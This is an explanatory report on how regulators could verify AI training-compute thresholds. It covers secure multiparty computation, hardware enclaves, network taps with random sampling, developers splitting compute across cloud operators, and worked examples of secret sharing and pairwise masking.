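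Crossing a compute threshold can bring a developer new duties and the threat of fines, and the operator supplying the compute may share the developer's interests. Heim and colleagues say that when the developer and operator are the same company or close partners, they have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They recommend outside scrutiny and suggest a whistleblower scheme. Cryptography alone cannot supply that scrutiny. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains in *What is secure-multiparty computation (SMPC) and what does it do?* that because the inputs stay hidden, someone has to check separately that they are accurate.

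### A proposal for bank supervisors

A proposal from finance is much closer in purpose to a compute threshold. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, even AIG and Lehman Brothers did not have to report their leverage (how much they relied on borrowed money) or several other risks that could spread to other firms. Supervisors needed to know how much risk had built up across the financial system, but each firm regarded its own positions as a trade secret.

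Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011), in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*, proposed that the firms compute the totals jointly. They demonstrated this with the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo for every quarter from June 1986 to December 2010. Their protocol recovered the exact total for the three banks from numbers that looked like noise. The loan figures were already public, so no bank had to trust the system with a secret. Abbe, Khandani and Lo also said that the protocol would run extremely fast even with several thousand participants, and they proved that it reveals nothing beyond the total if everyone follows it and nobody colludes.

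Abbe and colleagues accept that a bank could still enter a false figure, and they would keep the usual inspections and penalties. But they expect less lying than under ordinary reporting, because they think banks obscure their figures mainly to protect business secrets, and a guarantee of privacy would remove most of that motive.

Privacy removes only some of the reasons to underreport compute. Suppose operator A doesn't want operator B to know how much compute it sells to the developer. A private protocol removes that worry, and with it one reason to report 19 instead of 38. But if A and the developer are partners, they may want to hide that the total has crossed the threshold, which is what the protocol is designed to reveal. By reporting 19, A would keep the reported total below the threshold and spare its partner the legal duties. Privacy would not remove that motive, and it would make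 the false figure harder to find. A bank faces less temptation of this kind, because a high total for the whole banking system does not by itself put a new duty on any one bank.

### An enclave in place of a protocol

Another way to keep the figures from people is to send them all to an enclave, a protected area of a processor that runs known code on data the processor's owner cannot read. Heim and colleagues list Nvidia's H100 and data-center processors from AMD and Intel among the chips with this feature. They mainly had in mind a developer proving facts about its own work to an operator or a regulator, and in 2024 they cautioned that nobody had fully validated this in production. But an enclave could also do the job of the imaginary trusted party and add up the operators' figures.

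Before sending anything, each operator would want proof that the machine was running the agreed program inside a genuine enclave. It gets this from remote attestation, which typically goes as follows:

1. The regulator and the operators agree on a short program that adds the figures, compares the total with 100 and releases only "yes" or "no". Each of them computes the program's fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single line.
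2. The host loads the program into an enclave. The processor computes the fingerprint of what it has actually loaded, and the program creates a new pair of encryption keys. The private key never leaves the enclave.
3. Operator A sends the enclave a fresh random number, so that the host cannot answer with an old report.
4. The processor produces a report containing the fingerprint, A's random number and the public key. It signs the report with a secret key that can be traced back to the chip's manufacturer.
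5. A checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, the fingerprint against its own copy and the random number against the one it sent. It also checks that the processor has the latest security updates.
6. If everything matches, A encrypts its 38 with the public key and sends it. The other operators do the same, and the enclave releases "yes".

The advantages of an enclave over a protocol are that operators can send their figures and go offline, and that the program can check the figures more thoroughly without becoming much slower. For instance, it could compare A's figure with the number of chips A had declared, and flag a figure of 19 for A to explain before adding it in. The program would find the anomaly without any person seeing the other three figures.

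In exchange, everyone has to trust the manufacturer and the hardware. In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines defeated the enclaves in current processors. This matters here because someone has to host the machine. If operator A hosts it, A's staff have physical access to the hardware that holds competitors' figures. If the regulator hosts it, operators are again relying on the regulator's good behaviour.

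Bogetoft and colleagues objected to this approach long before those attacks. They argued that even if nobody can break the hardware, the box still holds all the data in readable form, and someone has to install it, update it and back it up. The parties must therefore negotiate again over who may do what, and an attacker has a single target. Bogetoft and colleagues thought it more natural for each party in a multiparty computation to use secure hardware to protect its own part. Operator A would keep its own figure and its shares of the other operators' figures in an enclave, and an intruder who broke into it would still lack the shares held elsewhere.

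## The view that operators' totals are too little evidence

The four operators' figures add up to 108 whether an official, an accountant, a protocol or an enclave does the adding. Many researchers who work on verifying AI treaties think that even a correct total is little evidence of whether anyone is following the rules. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues this for rival states such as the US and China, each of which would want to check that the other was keeping to an agreement.

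Cankaya gives examples of rules that such states might adopt. Developers would have to keep their systems' written reasoning readable to humans, report systems during and after training, and get approval before deploying a system, even inside the company. Nobody could use a system for forbidden purposes such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Cankaya expects that coarse figures, such as a model's total training operations or the split between training and inference (running a finished model), would not be enough to catch secret violations of these rules.

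Operators' totals cannot distinguish between workloads that use the same amount of compute. Two models can each take 108 units to train, one with readable reasoning and one without. An approved model that spends a month writing fraudulent emails may use as much compute as one that spends the month answering customers. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every workload, down to each forward pass (a single run of data through a model). With that evidence, a verifier could in principle check any rule, including rules that nobody had thought of when the recording began.

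### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Cankaya's design relies on hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that lets an operator check the program in an enclave. A hash can serve as a commitment, a cryptographic seal that hides data now and prevents anyone from changing it later. The system would work as follows:

1. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, compute hashes of all data passing between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The verifier receives only the hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fiber gives the operator the same signal, so it can confirm that nothing else leaves.
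2. The operator stores the data itself and writes a manifest that describes it, for instance by stating that one run of hashes covers the answer to a customer's prompt.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random and demands the data behind them. The operator cannot substitute other data, because the hashes would no longer match.
4. The data goes into a sealed facility inside the operator's data center. At least three separate sets of computers, trusted respectively by the operator, the verifier and a third party, re-run the work and check that it gives the recorded output. Software then checks the work against the agreed rules.
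5. If the computers agree, they release a short result. When there is no problem, this might be just the list of hashes they checked.

An operator that cannot produce matching data fails outright. If the re-run gives a different output, or the computers' results differ from each other, the parties investigate.

Random sampling limits how many records the verifier has to check. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, its chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula assumes that a check never misses a false record, and it doesn't depend on the size of the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) reports that 3,200 checks would detect false reporting in 0.1 percent of records with 96 percent confidence. If every record stood for the same amount of compute, 0.1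 percent of the 108 units would be about 10^23 operations, far less than the 30 percent error that the European Commission accepts in a declared total.

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed facility. They could let an operator show, without revealing private data, that a declared model produced a declared output. Cankaya estimates that in a fleet of 200,000 chips running a fairly small model, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of requests had broken the rules. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips to produce the same number of proofs.

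### Why training is harder to check

The most detailed plan for a tap covers the cables that connect a data center to the outside. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by Cankaya and colleagues, describes a device that hashes the contents of the traffic and scrambles or fixes details in which an operator could hide a message, such as the timing of packets. According to Cankaya, such taps would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data center's price.

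The device would still allow a serious leak, because an AI model's output can vary slightly for technical reasons, and an operator could use that variation to smuggle out about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in less than three days. To close this leak, operators would have to make their models' output exactly reproducible, which some developers have already done for inference.

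Cankaya and colleagues have tested parts of the design in a software simulation. The simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second. They expect faster hardware to close that gap, and think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* has since benchmarked the hashing step on ordinary processors and specialised network hardware.

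A tap on the outside cables makes it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but it doesn't reveal the computation itself. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data, so a verifier would need to put the whole cluster inside one monitored perimeter or sample the traffic on its internal cables. In a discussion of the draft, Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready. Today's thresholds count training compute, so this order is awkward for anyone enforcing them.

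The case of several operators is harder still. One reader asked whether the system would rule out training across multiple data centers. Cankaya called this a tricky edge case and proposed treating each site as an island, with random sampling of the cables between them. Cankaya also expected that larger clusters would probably make it unnecessary to spread the main training run across sites. This edge case would arise if operators A, B, C and D trained one model together.

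### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that drew on 18 expert interviews, sets out four things a verifier would have to establish: that developers did the work they declared, that this work followed the rules, that declared data centers did no other large-scale work, and that nobody had hidden data centers. A scheme is only about as strong as its evidence on the weakest of these four points.

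In these terms, the total from operators A to D is one declaration that still needs checking. It also leaves out any operator that nobody knows about. Taps miss such operators too, since a verifier can only install them at sites it has found.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle answer all four questions by itself:

| Layer | How it would work | How ready it is |
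|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Limited versions exist but are probably hackable; replacing insecure chips could mean replacing millions |
| Network taps | Devices record data moving between chips and compare it with declared work | Some versions could be added to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Devices measure signs of activity such as power use, while trusted computers re-run samples of declared work | Could be added to existing chips, but technical problems remain unsolved |
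| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations in confidence | Ready to set up; success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Verifiers question employees and look for inconsistencies | Has precedents; success depends on how well employees can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence with or without cooperation | Already practised; other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

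Cankaya's system uses taps, which belong to the second layer, and re-runs work, which belongs to the third. Baker and colleagues thought operators could probably get around all three technical layers until research made substantial progress. They also found that most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. The 2026 proposals address several of these problems, but nobody is known to have tested a complete system at a working AI data center.

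*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reached a more hopeful conclusion. It found that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware, though others would need major investment in new equipment.

The layers that rely on people could start much sooner. Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff. They argue that whistleblower programs could work even if a developer spread its training over many smaller clusters. However, an employee at operator B might know about B's 31 units without knowing they were part of a larger run. AI systems may also take over more of the work, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

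### Rules about totals and rules about workloads

Cankaya's argument is strong for the rules Cankaya has in mind, but the laws in the EU, California and New York use the total to decide which models they cover. A regulator therefore needs the total, and even perfect evidence about one forward pass would not show whether a model had crossed 10^26 operations. If the second developer's 85 is accurate and complete, the regulator can apply the test without examining what the chips were doing.

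A total of 108 is less conclusive, because it may include operations that the law does not count, and only evidence about the workloads can separate those out. Once a model is covered, the developer's main duties also concern the model itself, and the total is no evidence that the developer has evaluated the model or reduced its risks.

Baker and colleagues also warn that proving a model took fewer than some number of operations does not prove it is safe. The threshold is a rough stand-in for dangerous capabilities, so a developer can obey it and still produce a model with the capabilities that worried lawmakers.

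Some rules fall between the two kinds. Inspectors enforcing a treaty that banned large training runs would need to know how much compute a country had used and whether the work was training. A draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires both. Inspectors would continuously verify total chip use at declared clusters, and operators would declare their workloads. If inspectors could not rule out banned work on some chips, those chips would have to be switched off.

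A verifier may also be able to enforce a rule about workloads without recording them. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, another MIRI project, tested limits on how fast chips can exchange data. Training needs much more of this exchange than inference, so a suitable limit could block training and still allow inference. This would help enforce a ban on training, but it would not show whether someone was using an approved model for fraud.

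Readers of Cankaya's draft pointed out a further weakness in rules about use. The system would rely partly on AI inspectors to judge whether work was forbidden, and they would sometimes flag permitted work. If an inspector wrongly flagged one record in a thousand, a sample of 3,200 would produce about three false alarms. If an operator misused 0.1 percent of its workloads, the inspector would also flag about three real violations. The verifier would see six flags instead of three and might attribute them all to error. One reader contrasted this with a hard limit on operations. A total has its own errors, but people can at least agree on what it means to exceed a limit of 100.

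### Using totals to choose whom to inspect

Supporters of totals can reply that a regulator needs a way to decide where to look. On-site inspection of data centers is possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. If a regulator can inspect only a few developers closely, a total of 108 is a reason to start with the first developer instead of the second.

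Following operators' totals works for finding large training runs but badly for finding misuse that takes little compute, because the regulator will spend its time on the biggest customers. Random checks would give it some chance of catching misuse by smaller customers.

The reply is that a regulator that can inspect workloads can calculate the total itself. Baker and colleagues note that training compute follows from a model's design and its training data. Inspectors who had confirmed both could apply the Commission's formula for parameters and tokens without the operators' bills. Cankaya adds that re-running work can show how heavily it used the chips. That measurement would replace the 34 percent utilization that the operators assumed in their figures.

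The rejoinder is right about an inspector with access to the whole training run. But an inspector at operator A alone would find 38 units of work. If a half-trained model arrived over A's cables, the inspector would know that training had also happened elsewhere, but not necessarily how much. To get the total, someone would have to combine evidence from all four operators, and each would have the same reasons to keep its figure private. The sealed facility at each site could instead certify that operator's figure, and a protocol could add the four certified figures without showing them to anyone.

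## How often one developer's compute is spread over several operators

Adding up figures from several operators is worthwhile only if no single operator can work out the total alone. If operator A had supplied all 108 units in the example, it would know that its customer had crossed the threshold and could tell the regulator. The case for a protocol therefore depends partly on how many real developers buy compute from several operators, as the one in the example does.

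### Who supplies OpenAI and Anthropic

Built In's *OpenAI Is Building Its Own Global AI Infrastructure* reports that from 2019 to 2023, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required it to run all its training and inference on a single cloud, Microsoft's Azure. In February 2025 OpenAI had to stagger the launch of GPT-4.5 because it had "run out of GPUs", according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. A few months later OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated, and OpenAI became free to buy capacity wherever it could find it. By March 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed five clouds: Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave and Google. It had also agreed to buy capacity from the chipmaker Cerebras. SiliconANGLE (2026) put OpenAI's cloud contracts at $600 billion, compared with revenue of about $13 billion in 2025.

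Anthropic disclosed its main contracts in the prospectus for its share sale in autumn 2026. The figures below for Google, Microsoft and Lambda come from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, the figure for SpaceX comes from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, and the figure for Amazon comes from Mint's *Explained*.

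| Operator | Anthropic's commitment | Share of the five | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | 28% | 2033 |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 27% | 2029 |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | 25% | 2036 |
| Microsoft | at least $47.2 billion | 11% | 2033 |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | 9% | 2034 |

These commitments are spread more evenly than the compute in the example, where operator A supplied 35 percent. But the contracts run for different lengths of time, and if Anthropic spent the money evenly over each contract's term, SpaceX could receive about three times as much per year as Amazon. Either side can also now cancel most of the Lambda commitment, because Lambda missed a deadline to lease a site.

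Spending is also a poor measure here of how many operations the chips perform. Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft the agreed minimum even if it leaves chips idle. An operator that calculated compute from these payments, instead of from the hours the chips were in use, would report too much.

None of these contracts proves that several operators helped to train the same model. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so more than one operator probably supplies compute for training. But Anthropic could train each version of Claude with one operator and use the others to serve customers. Anthropic says only that it uses more than a million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude".

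### Developers with their own data centers

Google, Meta and xAI mainly use their own data centers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited Google as a company that builds AI data centers for its own products, and Meta as one that supplies compute mostly to itself. xAI trains its Grok models in the Colossus data centers in Memphis, which belong to its parent company, SpaceX. None of the three relies only on its own data centers. Meta, for example, has reportedly signed a deal with Cerebras.

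For these developers, one company sees nearly all of the compute, so there is little to add up. But that company also has the legal duty, so a regulator can't treat its figure as independent evidence. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to inspect such companies directly and could learn from how financial regulators supervise corporations that own banks.

The two groups are also becoming harder to tell apart. Quartz (2026) reported in May that SpaceX rents the full capacity of Colossus 1, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, to Anthropic. Google supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic while training its own models. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers. According to UA.News, partners will provide the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. A reporting law would have to specify whether Anthropic or its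 partner counts as the operator, or each might assume that the other was reporting.

### Ordinary use and deliberate splitting

Developers have many reasons besides concealment to use several operators. The most obvious is that no single operator has enough chips to spare. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) describes Anthropic struggling to get capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly see it as a competitor. Anthropic also wants to depend less on any one supplier, and has written software that distributes its work across different makes of chip. OpenAI gives scale and reliability as its reasons.

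This spreading looks quite different from an attempt to stay below a threshold. Microsoft's contract, one of the smaller ones in the table, would bring in about $6.7 billion a year if Anthropic spent the $47.2 billion evenly over seven years. At Heim and Egan's 2023 estimate of $350 million for 10^26 operations, that would buy 19 times the threshold every year, and probably more now because newer chips do more operations per dollar. Microsoft would therefore know without the other operators' figures that Anthropic's total had crossed 10^26, as would each of the other four operators once its contract was running at full scale.

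For the largest developers, then, the regulator would learn nothing new from a joint sum of everything they bought. A developer deliberately splitting its work would have to keep its compute at each operator below the threshold, and would probably avoid announcing its contracts. It might also buy under several names, and operators would then have to link the accounts before they could add up its compute.

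A joint sum could still be useful in two situations. A smaller developer might cross the threshold only when its compute from all suppliers is added together, as in the example. Or a regulator might want the total compute used for one model by a developer whose overall use is far above the threshold, and find that several operators had each supplied part of it.

### Would splitting take more than ten operators?

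Heim and colleagues argue that deliberate splitting would be impractical for the most advanced models. They expect each new generation to need roughly ten times as much training compute as the last. If lawmakers set the threshold just above current models, the next generation will exceed it about tenfold, and a developer will need more than ten operators to stay below the threshold at each one. Few companies can supply compute on that scale, and Heim and colleagues think it would be hard to find enough of them, especially without anyone noticing.

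The arithmetic is easy to check. Call the total S and the threshold T. The smallest number of operators that can share the work while each stays below T is

n = ⌊S/T⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean "round down to a whole number". A total of exactly ten times the threshold needs eleven operators, because ten equal shares would each land on the threshold. But the example's total of 108 is only 1.08 times the threshold of 100, so two operators with 54 units each would be enough.

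The table below gives the minimum for three totals. The middle column applies if operators start comparing records once a customer reaches 50 percent of the threshold, one of the warning levels Egan and Heim suggested.

| Total (10^24 operations) | Each operator below 100 | Each operator below 50 | Each operator below 10 (EU threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 310 | 4 | 7 | 32 |
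| 1,000 | 11 | 21 | 101 |

So the argument holds for a tenfold jump but not for a model that only just crosses the threshold. Jumps are not always tenfold. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, about a threefold increase. If the threshold had been just above GPT-4's total, four operators could have split the work on GPT-5 and each stayed below it.

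Leading models have also passed the 10^26 threshold, which was above every existing model when Heim and colleagues were writing in 2024. Splitting is now harder for the leading developers, because their totals are further above the threshold, but easier for those slightly behind, who can now build a useful model that barely exceeds it. A model with about 1.6 times GPT-5's estimated compute would match the 108 units in the example.

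Spreading compute over several operators is difficult partly because each one must also have enough chips. To share 1,000 units over 90 days, eleven operators would each need about 35,000 H100s at the utilization assumed earlier. Splitting 108 units so that each operator's share stays below the EU threshold would also take eleven operators, but each would need only about 3,800 chips, which many more companies can supply.

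Heim and colleagues also expected splitting to hurt performance, because chips in distant data centers exchange data slowly. That obstacle looks smaller now, since Rahman judged from a simulation that developers could feasibly do large training runs across many small sites. OpenAI and Anthropic already manage contracts with at least five operators each. In principle, a developer could split almost 5 × 10^26 operations among five operators without any of them reaching 10^26. Ten-way splitting still looks impractical, but splitting across two to five operators would require little that the largest companies don't already do.

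### One operator after another

The formula is the same whether the developer uses its operators at the same time or one after another. Using them one after another is easier to detect, because each operator can see its customer computing fast enough to cross the threshold within months. If operators flagged any customer on course for 100 units in 90 days, the limit would be about 1.1 units a day. A developer that wanted its 108 units in 90 days and used one operator at a time would run at 1.2 units a day and exceed the limit from the start.

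The data flowing in and out of a cluster is a second clue, and Heim and colleagues point out that operators already meter it. If a customer uploads a large file, computes at full speed for three weeks, downloads a similar file and then cancels its contract, the operator has some reason to suspect that it hosted one stage of a longer training run.

However, a developer that could accept the delay could avoid a rate limit by taking 180 days instead of 90, which halves the rate to 0.6 units a day. The limit would also flag a lot of innocent work, because a company that serves a finished model to customers may use just as many chips. If Colossus 1's GPUs all performed like H100s at 34 percent utilization, they could supply 6.4 units a day, nearly six times the limit, without training anything. A high rate is therefore a reason to check what the customer did before and afterwards, which again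 requires combining records from several operators.

### Which work counts

How often a model's compute is spread over several operators also depends on what the law includes in the total. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count work that goes into improving a model's capabilities, at whatever stage it happens. Four kinds of work matter most:

- Pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large dataset, counts in full.
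- Reinforcement learning counts. Here the model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones.
- Other fine-tuning by the developer, on smaller and more specialised datasets, also counts.
- Generating synthetic data, the private training material that one model writes for another, counts too.

Pretraining is the easiest of these workloads for an operator to recognise. Heim and colleagues describe its typical signs as tens of thousands of chips running at a fairly constant rate, with regular communication patterns between them and little external network traffic. It is also the work developers have most reason to keep in one place.

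Reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation are different, because much or all of the computation is a model producing text, as it does for customers. A developer can easily do this work wherever it has spare chips. To use synthetic data generated elsewhere, for instance, it only has to move the finished text. So even a developer that isn't trying to hide anything could pretrain a model at one operator and do a large part of the remaining countable work at others.

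Spending figures give a rough idea of how much of an operator's total might count. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with at most 27 percent going to serving paying customers and at least 66 percent to training, research and internal use. If the developer in the example divided its compute the same way, at most about 29 of its 108 units would have gone to serving paying customers, leaving at least 79 for everything else. Some of that remainder would be failed experiments, which the Commission excludes. OpenAI's proportions may be quite different, since in a separate announcement about Nvidia systems it set aside three gigawatts for inference and two for training.

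Nobody outside these companies can make the division precisely. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Software that classifies workloads might help operators make their own estimates. Heim and colleagues cite research in which such software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. They caution that the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. The software also can't determine where a piece of text will end up.

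Suppose A and B pretrained the model in the example, C ran the reinforcement learning and D generated synthetic data. Pretraining accounts for only 69 of the countable total of 108. D saw only a model writing text. If the developer claimed that this text had gone to customers, D could not disprove it from its own records, and the total would fall to 93.

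## Adding figures with random masks and secret shares

Suppose the four operators have agreed on which work counts and calculated their figures as 38, 31, 24 and 15. They want the sum, 108, without showing the separate figures to each other or to the regulator. Two methods can do this with little more than random numbers and addition. In one, each operator splits its figure into secret shares and sends them to several servers. In the other, each operator adds a random mask to its figure, and the masks cancel when the regulator adds up the masked figures. Both methods keep the separate figures hidden if everyone is semi-honest and too few parties pool what they see to recover them.

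The methods use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 1,000, a total of 2,038 becomes 38, and −12 becomes 988. Without the wrapping, an announced number could reveal information about a hidden figure. If operator A added a random number between 0 and 999 to its figure and announced 1,020, everyone would know that the figure was at least 21. Modulo 1,000, A announces 20, and its figure could be anything.

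### Splitting each figure among three servers

In additive secret sharing, operator A picks two random numbers, say 512 and 901, and works out the third number that brings the sum to 38. That number is 625, because 512 + 901 + 625 = 2,038. A then sends one number to each of three servers, and the other operators do the same with their own figures.

| Operator | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 1,000 |
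|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | 901 | 625 | 38 |
| B | 274 | 660 | 97 | 31 |
| C | 845 | 133 | 46 | 24 |
| D | 309 | 718 | 988 | 15 |
| Subtotal | 940 | 412 | 756 | 108 |

Each server receives only its own column, adds it up and announces the subtotal. The three subtotals sum to 2,108, which is 108 modulo 1,000.

Suppose servers 1 and 2 pool the shares they received from A, which add up to 413. If A's figure is 38, the missing share must be 625. If the figure is 19, the share must be 606, and if it is 700, the share must be 287. Every possible figure fits exactly one value of the missing share, and all 1,000 values are equally likely, so the two shares reveal nothing more about A's figure. The same is true for any other pair of servers, however fast their computers are.

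The Boston pay study used this method with two servers. Each company's masked total was one share, and the mask was the other. The four operators could also use it without outside servers if each kept one share of its own figure and sent one to each of the other three.

The modulus must be larger than any possible total. With a modulus of 1,000, a true total of 1,050 would come out as 50, and a developer at more than ten times the threshold would appear to be well below it. A real system would use a far larger modulus, which would require almost no extra computation.

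### Sharing with a quorum

If server 3 breaks down before it announces its subtotal, the total can't be recovered from the other two. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) solved this problem with a scheme that needs only an agreed number of share-holders, called a quorum, to recover the secret together. It works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on.

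For a quorum of two, A draws a random line that has a height of 38 at x = 0. The scheme needs a prime modulus, so this version uses 1,009 instead of 1,000. If A picks a slope of 410, its line is

q(x) = 38 + 410x (mod 1,009)

and A sends the height at x = 1 to server 1, the height at x = 2 to server 2 and the height at x = 3 to server 3. The other operators draw lines of their own.

| Operator | Line | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
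|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 + 410x | 448 | 858 | 259 |
| B | 31 + 777x | 808 | 576 | 344 |
| C | 24 + 156x | 180 | 336 | 492 |
| D | 15 + 902x | 917 | 810 | 703 |
| Total | 108 + 227x | 335 | 562 | 789 |

The sum of several lines is another line, and its height at x = 0 is the sum of the hidden figures. If server 3 fails, the regulator can use the other two subtotals. The line rises by 227, from 335 at x = 1 to 562 at x = 2, so its height at x = 0 is 335 − 227 = 108. If server 1 fails instead, the regulator can find the same slope from the subtotals of servers 2 and 3 and subtract it twice from 562, which also gives 108.

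A single server's share reveals nothing about an operator's figure. Server 1 holds 448 from operator A, which fits a figure of 38 with a slope of 410, a figure of 19 with a slope of 429, or any other figure with a matching slope. But any two servers can now rebuild A's figure by pooling their shares, whereas the additive version took all three. Shamir suggested using 2k − 1 share-holders for a quorum of k. With five servers and a quorum of three, for example, the total could still be recovered if two servers failed, and intruders who broke into two others couldn't work out any operator's figure.

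The servers might have to keep their shares for months, because the legal count covers a model's whole training. An intruder who broke into server 1 in March and server 2 in June would then have a quorum. To prevent this, the servers can periodically replace their shares with new ones from a different random line that hides the same secret. An old share and a new share can't be combined to recover the secret, so the intruder would have to break into both servers between two replacements.

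### Masks that cancel

Pairwise masking needs only one server, which the regulator can run. Each pair of operators first agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. The four operators in this example form six pairs, whose secret numbers are 417 (A and B), 236 (A and C), 880 (A and D), 529 (B and C), 64 (B and D), and 703 (C and D).

| Operator | Figure | Masks | Number sent to the regulator |
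|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | + 417 + 236 + 880 | 571 |
| B | 31 | − 417 + 529 + 64 | 207 |
| C | 24 | − 236 − 529 + 703 | 962 |
| D | 15 | − 880 − 64 − 703 | 368 |
| Sum modulo 1,000 | 108 | 0 | 108 |

In general, operator u with figure x_u sends

y_u = x_u + Σ_{v>u} s_{u,v} − Σ_{v<u} s_{v,u} (mod R)

where s_{u,v} is the number that u and v have agreed on, R is the modulus, and the operators are in some fixed order, such as alphabetical. Each s appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the regulator's sum contains only the figures.

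The regulator cannot work out each operator's figure from the numbers in the last column. If A's figure were 48, B's were 21 and their common mask were 407, each would still have sent the same number. Any other set of figures with the same total would also produce these numbers with some set of masks.

Operators can agree on a mask over an open line with Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Here is a toy version with base 5 and modulus 23, both public:

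1. A picks the secret number 6 and announces 5^6, which is 8 modulo 23.
2. B picks the secret number 15 and announces 5^15, which is 19.
3. A raises B's 19 to the power 6 and gets 2. B raises A's 8 to the power 15 and also gets 2.

Both now hold the number 2, because each has calculated 5 to the power 6 × 15. An eavesdropper has seen only 8 and 19. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the common number from the announced ones. The operators then feed the common number into a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short seed into as many random-looking numbers as they need. Masks made this way are slightly weaker in theory than shares, because their secrecy depends on the eavesdropper having limited computing power.

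Operators need new masks for every sum. If A used the same masks two quarters in a row, the regulator could subtract one of A's messages from the other and see how much A's figure had changed.

### When an operator drops out

Suppose operator D agrees on masks with the others, but its system fails before it sends its message, 368. The regulator adds the other three messages and gets 740. The correct sum for A, B and C is 93, but their messages still contain the masks that D's message would have cancelled.

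*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem for mobile phones, which often lose their connections. The researchers, mostly at Google, wanted to use masking in federated learning, where many phones improve a shared model using private data and a server needs only the sum of their changes.

The regulator can ask A, B and C for the numbers they had agreed on with D, which are 880, 64 and 703, and use them to correct 740 to 93. But if C also fails before it answers, the regulator has to ask about C's masks too, and in the worst case this goes on for as many rounds as there are participants.

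Bonawitz and colleagues use Shamir's scheme to avoid the repeated questions. Before anyone sends a figure, each participant splits the secret number used to generate its masks into shares and gives one to every other participant. If D disappears, a quorum of the others can rebuild D's secret number, and the regulator can use it to calculate all of D's masks.

However, D may only be slow. If its 368 arrives after the regulator has calculated the masks, the regulator can add 880, 64 and 703 to it, get 2,015, and read off D's figure of 15. A dishonest regulator could also do this deliberately by pretending that D's message never arrived.

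This is why each participant needs a second mask, which it shares with nobody in usable form. Say D's second mask is 290. It splits this number into shares as well, and sends 658 instead of 368. For each participant the regulator must now choose between two requests:

- If D has dropped out, the others release their shares of its secret number but keep their shares of the 290. If D's message then arrives late, the regulator can reduce it only to 305, which reveals nothing about the 15.
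- If D's message has arrived in time, the others release their shares of the 290 and keep the rest. The regulator subtracts the 290, and D's pairwise masks cancel as usual.

An honest participant never releases both kinds of share for the same operator. For four operators, Bonawitz and colleagues' rules require a quorum of three, so the regulator can still get a total if one operator is missing, but not if two are.

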